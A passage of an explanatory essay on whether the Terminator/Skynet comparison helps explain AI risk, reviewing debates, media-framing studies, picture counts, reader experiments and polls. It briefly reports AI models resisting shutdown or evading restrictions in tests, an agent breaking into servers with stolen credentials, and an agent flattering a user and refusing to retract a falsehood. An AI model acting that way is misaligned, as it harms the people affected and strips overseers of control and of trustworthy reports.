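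They also argued about whether sensible people would give a powerful machine a bad objective. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this showed Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and had to change it. LeCun saw the change as an ordinary correction, like adding seat belts to cars. He thought existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity with climate change.

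By the end they agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that people must be able to revise them. They still disagreed about how likely someone is to accidentally build a system too powerful for people to survive and impossible to correct. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to accept the remaining risk.

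### The sceptics in 2026

LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. In tests in 2025 and 2026, however, some AI models resisted shutdown or got around restrictions to finish a task, so his point is no longer a safe reassurance. These results support Russell's argument about the motive, but they don't show that such a system could defeat the people running it.

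Recent sceptics focus more on what AI can do and what people will let it do. In *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), the columnist Rich Lowry argues that people have seen how *Terminator* ends and are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI their nuclear weapons. He may well be right about nuclear weapons, but his argument is less convincing for military AI in general, since Kellman and Bahr reported in July that the US Defense Department was rapidly accelerating its use of AI, four decades after the film came out.

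In his September 2026 R Street Institute column, *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, Steven Greenhut is more worried than the title suggests. He found his conversations with an AI agent "downright creepy". It flattered him about a car purchase and a dispute, became harsh when he asked for honesty, and didn't retract a false statement about a book even after he told it he was the author. He cites a report of 1,664 incidents of lost control in 2026 and compares it to the moment before Skynet becomes self-aware.

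Greenhut mainly objects to regulation. He thinks legislators who struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles have no chance of controlling systems that mystify their own creators, and that new rules would slow useful products and protect big companies from smaller rivals. Even if he is right, the danger could still be serious. If anything, a technology that governments can't control is a reason to worry more. Greenhut also misremembers the film. He writes that there was no single plug to pull and that a system called Legion soon replaced Skynet, but those details come from the 2003 and 2019 sequels.

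In *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that we aren't in a Terminator film because today's AI depends on people for constant electricity, hardware and maintenance, so they can unplug it. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse. Until then, Gyges's solution is to make companies monitor their systems, as airlines and power plants already have to do.

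This is a better argument than the one about instincts, because it doesn't depend on the machine's goals. But the agent in July used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers, so an escaped system might be able to use somebody else's warehouse. An off-switch also helps only if someone notices in time that it's needed, and Skynet's operators didn't.

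## What studies show about coverage and audiences

Skynet could be a bad way to explain the danger even if it is a fairly accurate picture of it. Readers might laugh at the comparison or become afraid of the wrong thing. Both sides have confident opinions about how readers react, and most of these opinions come from conversations.

### Ridicule, fear or attention

Kelsey Piper expects the films to cause ridicule, while researchers who think the danger is imaginary expect them to cause fear. The BBC article that Matthew Yglesias criticised in Slow Boring compared *Terminator* to *Jaws*, which influenced many people's opinions of sharks in a way that didn't match the science.

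Defenders of the comparison expect it to win attention. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the campaign to prepare for asteroid impacts, which gained lasting support from both American parties. Ord gives some of the credit to *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, films about objects from space hitting the Earth. But he also says people had already seen news of a comet hitting Jupiter, so it's hard to tell how much the films added. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

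skluug also thinks that rejecting the comparison can backfire. If a researcher promises that the danger is nothing like *Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the researcher is hiding something. Piper's preferred comparison was the cigarette company Philip Morris, and skluug thought that this didn't sound like a threat to everyone's life.

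One commenter replied that the comparison's effect depends on who is listening. The commenter argued that busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and that engineers and policy officials, whose jobs reward practical thinking, are especially likely to reject one that looks silly. They may also suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug accepted much of this and withdrew an accusation that rejecting the comparison was "fundamentally dishonest", but still thought that a large, publicly funded research effort would need ordinary voters' support. Another commenter had found that the comparison made the danger feel more real, and that people easily set aside the time travel once someone pointed out the differences. Yglesias says he isn't sure persuading the public matters much.

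The commenter's point about engineers and officials is plausible, but the experiments so far have used students and members of the general public, so they can't settle it.

### Film references in articles

The largest count of news stories is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers searched 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and looked for four frames in the 125,567 that mentioned AI. "Competition" presents AI as a race between countries or companies, "World Without Work" is about machines replacing workers, "Economic Gold Rush" is about the wealth AI might create, and "Killer Robots" is about lethal autonomous weapons.

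| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

"Killer Robots" therefore appeared in about 1 in 260 articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, and many of those were plain financial reporting. The share of "Killer Robots" peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as "Competition". Imbrie and colleagues note that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was very active that year.

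The share fell because newspapers were publishing much more about AI in general, so the drop doesn't mean that readers saw fewer of these stories. The 96 uses in 2020 are well above the yearly average of 53.

The bigger difficulty is that the search terms didn't include "Terminator" or "Skynet". An article qualified if it mentioned AI together with terms such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" or "Martens Clause", a treaty provision that protects people in war where no specific rule applies. "Threat to humanity" and "existential risk" also qualified, so the total includes some articles about AI taking over, but most of the listed terms concern weapons. The search would therefore count a sober report on treaty negotiations but might miss a story that compared a chatbot to Skynet. The figure of 480 is a reasonable measure of how often the press discussed autonomous weapons, but a poor measure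 of how often it used the Terminator framing.

Lucy Obozintsev (2018) counted film references in AI news coverage for her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*. She took a random tenth of the stories with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening from the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today and CNN between 2007 and 2017, which gave her 64 stories. Nine referred to fictional AI, and these included four mentions of the *Terminator* films and three of HAL. The *Terminator* references typically came up in stories about autonomous weapons, the subject that the film's android fits best, while HAL appeared in stories about machines that might sound or think like people.

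The sample is too small for a precise estimate. If the four mentions came from four different stories, the true share could be from about 2 to 15 percent. Most of the stories were favourable to AI. Obozintsev classed 43 of the 64 as presenting AI as social progress and 21 as presenting it as a Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, and some stories did both. The count of 21 is uncertain because her reliability check suggested that chance might explain much of her agreement with a second coder about which stories belonged in that group.

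Obozintsev cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times. They found that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although concern about losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

Work on other countries also suggests that the text of articles contains little science fiction. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) used software to sort 4,968 German press articles from 2018 to 2021 by topic, and found that the economic value of AI dominated. In Britain, Graves-Sandriman (2026) analysed 240 newspaper and web articles about generative AI from 2023 in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, and found that journalists often presented the technology as revolutionary, important and human-like. The human-like portrayal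 is the closest to the films, though it does not necessarily make the technology seem murderous.

Researchers disagree about whether coverage is becoming more negative. Graves-Sandriman contrasts Chuan and colleagues, who found that American coverage grew more negative between 2009 and 2018, with Korneeva and colleagues, who found that British and American coverage grew more positive between 1980 and 2020. The studies cover different periods and newspapers, so both could be right.

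Journalists can also write about human extinction without mentioning a film. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães instead criticised them for treating AI as inevitable and so serving the interests of big technology companies. Unlike a reference to *The Terminator*, a comparison with nuclear weapons at least reminds readers that governments can regulate a dangerous technology.

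### Counting the pictures

All of these searches would miss a photograph of the Terminator's metal skull above an otherwise sensible article. Sam Altman, Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about such photographs as if every article had one.

The German quality press illustrates articles about AI with people much more often than with robots. Researchers classified what appeared in 818 pictures from 589 articles about AI in six national newspapers and magazines, including Der Spiegel and Die Zeit. They compared 2019 with the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. People made up 44 percent of the things pictured in 2019 and 45 percent in the later period, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 percent to 13 percent. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT changed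 journalists' idea of AI from a humanlike robot to a program that people use every day.

When editors chose a robot, it almost always looked human. In the later period, 97 percent of the 67 robots were humanoid. But the researchers didn't count Terminators separately from friendly white plastic robots, and they left out tabloids, where Terminator skulls might be more common. Nobody seems to have published a count of Terminator pictures.

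Online news may look different. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to group pictures from AItopics, a website that collects articles about AI. Robots were the most common type, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019. They also identified a sensationalist style, which uses colours and symbols to provoke an emotional reaction. The contrast with Germany may be because printed newspapers often run a portrait of the person in the story, while a website may need a stock picture quickly.

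The complaints of Altman, LeCun and Yudkowsky may also reflect the kind of articles they notice. People who work on AI are likely to remember stories about its dangers, which seem to feature robots more often than stories about business software do. *Robots and Code*, a study of German articles on AI risks from 2024, describes robots and androids as a trend in such coverage. Pictures of military AI often show humanoid robots that carry weapons, march like soldiers or press nuclear buttons, according to AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024), which connects some of them with the Terminator. Neither work supports an exact figure for how common Terminator images are, but they could be rare in AI coverage overall and still common in stories about AI's dangers.

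These pictures are hard to replace. Better Images of AI, a London organisation, commissions artists to make alternatives that anyone can use. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher praises its work but says that none of its pictures suited the material she was preparing for a healthcare client.

### Experiments on readers

The best evidence about audiences concerns the phrase "killer robots". In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans to test the accusation that campaigners were using the phrase to scare people. Half read about autonomous weapons in dry military language, while the other half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40 percent of respondents strongly opposed such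 weapons, and most supported a campaign to ban them under either wording.

A reader of the blog objected that the phrase might have the opposite effect and make a serious issue sound like a comic book. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both predictions and that neither had come true. Campaigners had told her they chose the phrase mainly to interest the media, and she thought this had worked.

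Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested the films' effect more directly in an experiment published in 2018. They asked another 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half were asked afterwards. In their summary for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter report that neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the public as a whole.

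People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and the reminder made the most devoted viewers more opposed still. The first result might only mean that people who already distrust machines enjoy films about them. The second is better evidence that the films matter, because the reminder was assigned at random. But it concerns a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

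The experiment counts against the idea that a passing reference to *Terminator* frightens the average reader. It is weaker evidence about the films themselves, because both groups included people whom the films may already have influenced. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, since with two groups of 500 and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. And the questions were about weapons, so the answers don't show how people would react to an argument about misaligned goals.

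Obozintsev also ran an experiment in which 176 students each read one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions. One version described benefits such as better medical treatment, another described dangers such as insurers raising fees for depressed customers, a third included both, and the fourth included neither. The students then answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

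Which version of the article students read made little difference, though those who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. But she ran roughly three dozen statistical tests, and one or two would normally look significant by chance even if the articles had no effect. She also didn't check that the students had read the article, and she thought emotion-reading software might have been too tame a subject.

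When Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". She had just asked them how worried and afraid they felt, which may have steered them towards gloomy answers. Even so, they did not firmly expect machines to take over. When she asked whether machines might become smart enough to control humans, their average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely on the side of agreement.

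Young and Carpenter found something similar when they asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons. Few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. The films seem to be much better at giving people a picture of AI than reasons to fear it. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that films sway people's judgement of what will happen, though it fits his milder complaint that they determine where a conversation starts.

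A taste for science fiction doesn't generally make people hostile to technology, either. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support research into uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction with support for AI. These surveys can't separate the effect of the films from the tastes of people who choose them, but they make it hard to argue that frightening stories simply make viewers afraid of technology.

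An inexpensive experiment could test the dispute. Researchers would give three groups the same short explanation of misaligned goals. One group would also read a comparison to Skynet, another would read an explicit denial that the danger is like *Terminator*, and the third would see no mention of the film. Researchers would then ask participants how serious the danger is and how it might come about, because a comparison could make people take AI risk more seriously while leaving them with the wrong idea of it. The participants would need to include engineers and officials as well as the public. A commenter on skluug's post suggested testing rival messages in a similar way, but neither Carpenter's experiments nor Obozintsev's did so.

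### Polls about human survival

By 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they worried AI could threaten human survival. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll that Obozintsev cites, 44 percent of respondents were worried that AI might threaten humanity, with 16 percent very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried.

*Terminator* was already famous in 2015 and its fame has changed little since, so the films can't by themselves explain why worry grew. In those years AI systems became far more capable, prominent researchers began to warn about extinction, and incidents such as the July 2026 break-in made the news. The films may have helped people imagine what the warnings meant, but a poll can't show this without a comparison group of Americans who don't know the films.

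The answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2016, 15 percent of respondents to a CBS News poll called advancing AI dangerous, while 53 percent called it important. A year later, half of the 2,200 Americans in a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was "humanity's greatest threat". Opinion probably didn't change that much in a year. Respondents in the first poll had to choose between several descriptions, while those in the second were asked whether they agreed with a dramatic one.

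Recent polls cast doubt on the idea that the films made the subject too ridiculous for the public to take seriously, because most Americans are worried about it. They might still be worried about the wrong thing, as Russell fears. Someone who expects metal skeletons and someone who expects an AI with a badly chosen objective can both answer "very concerned".
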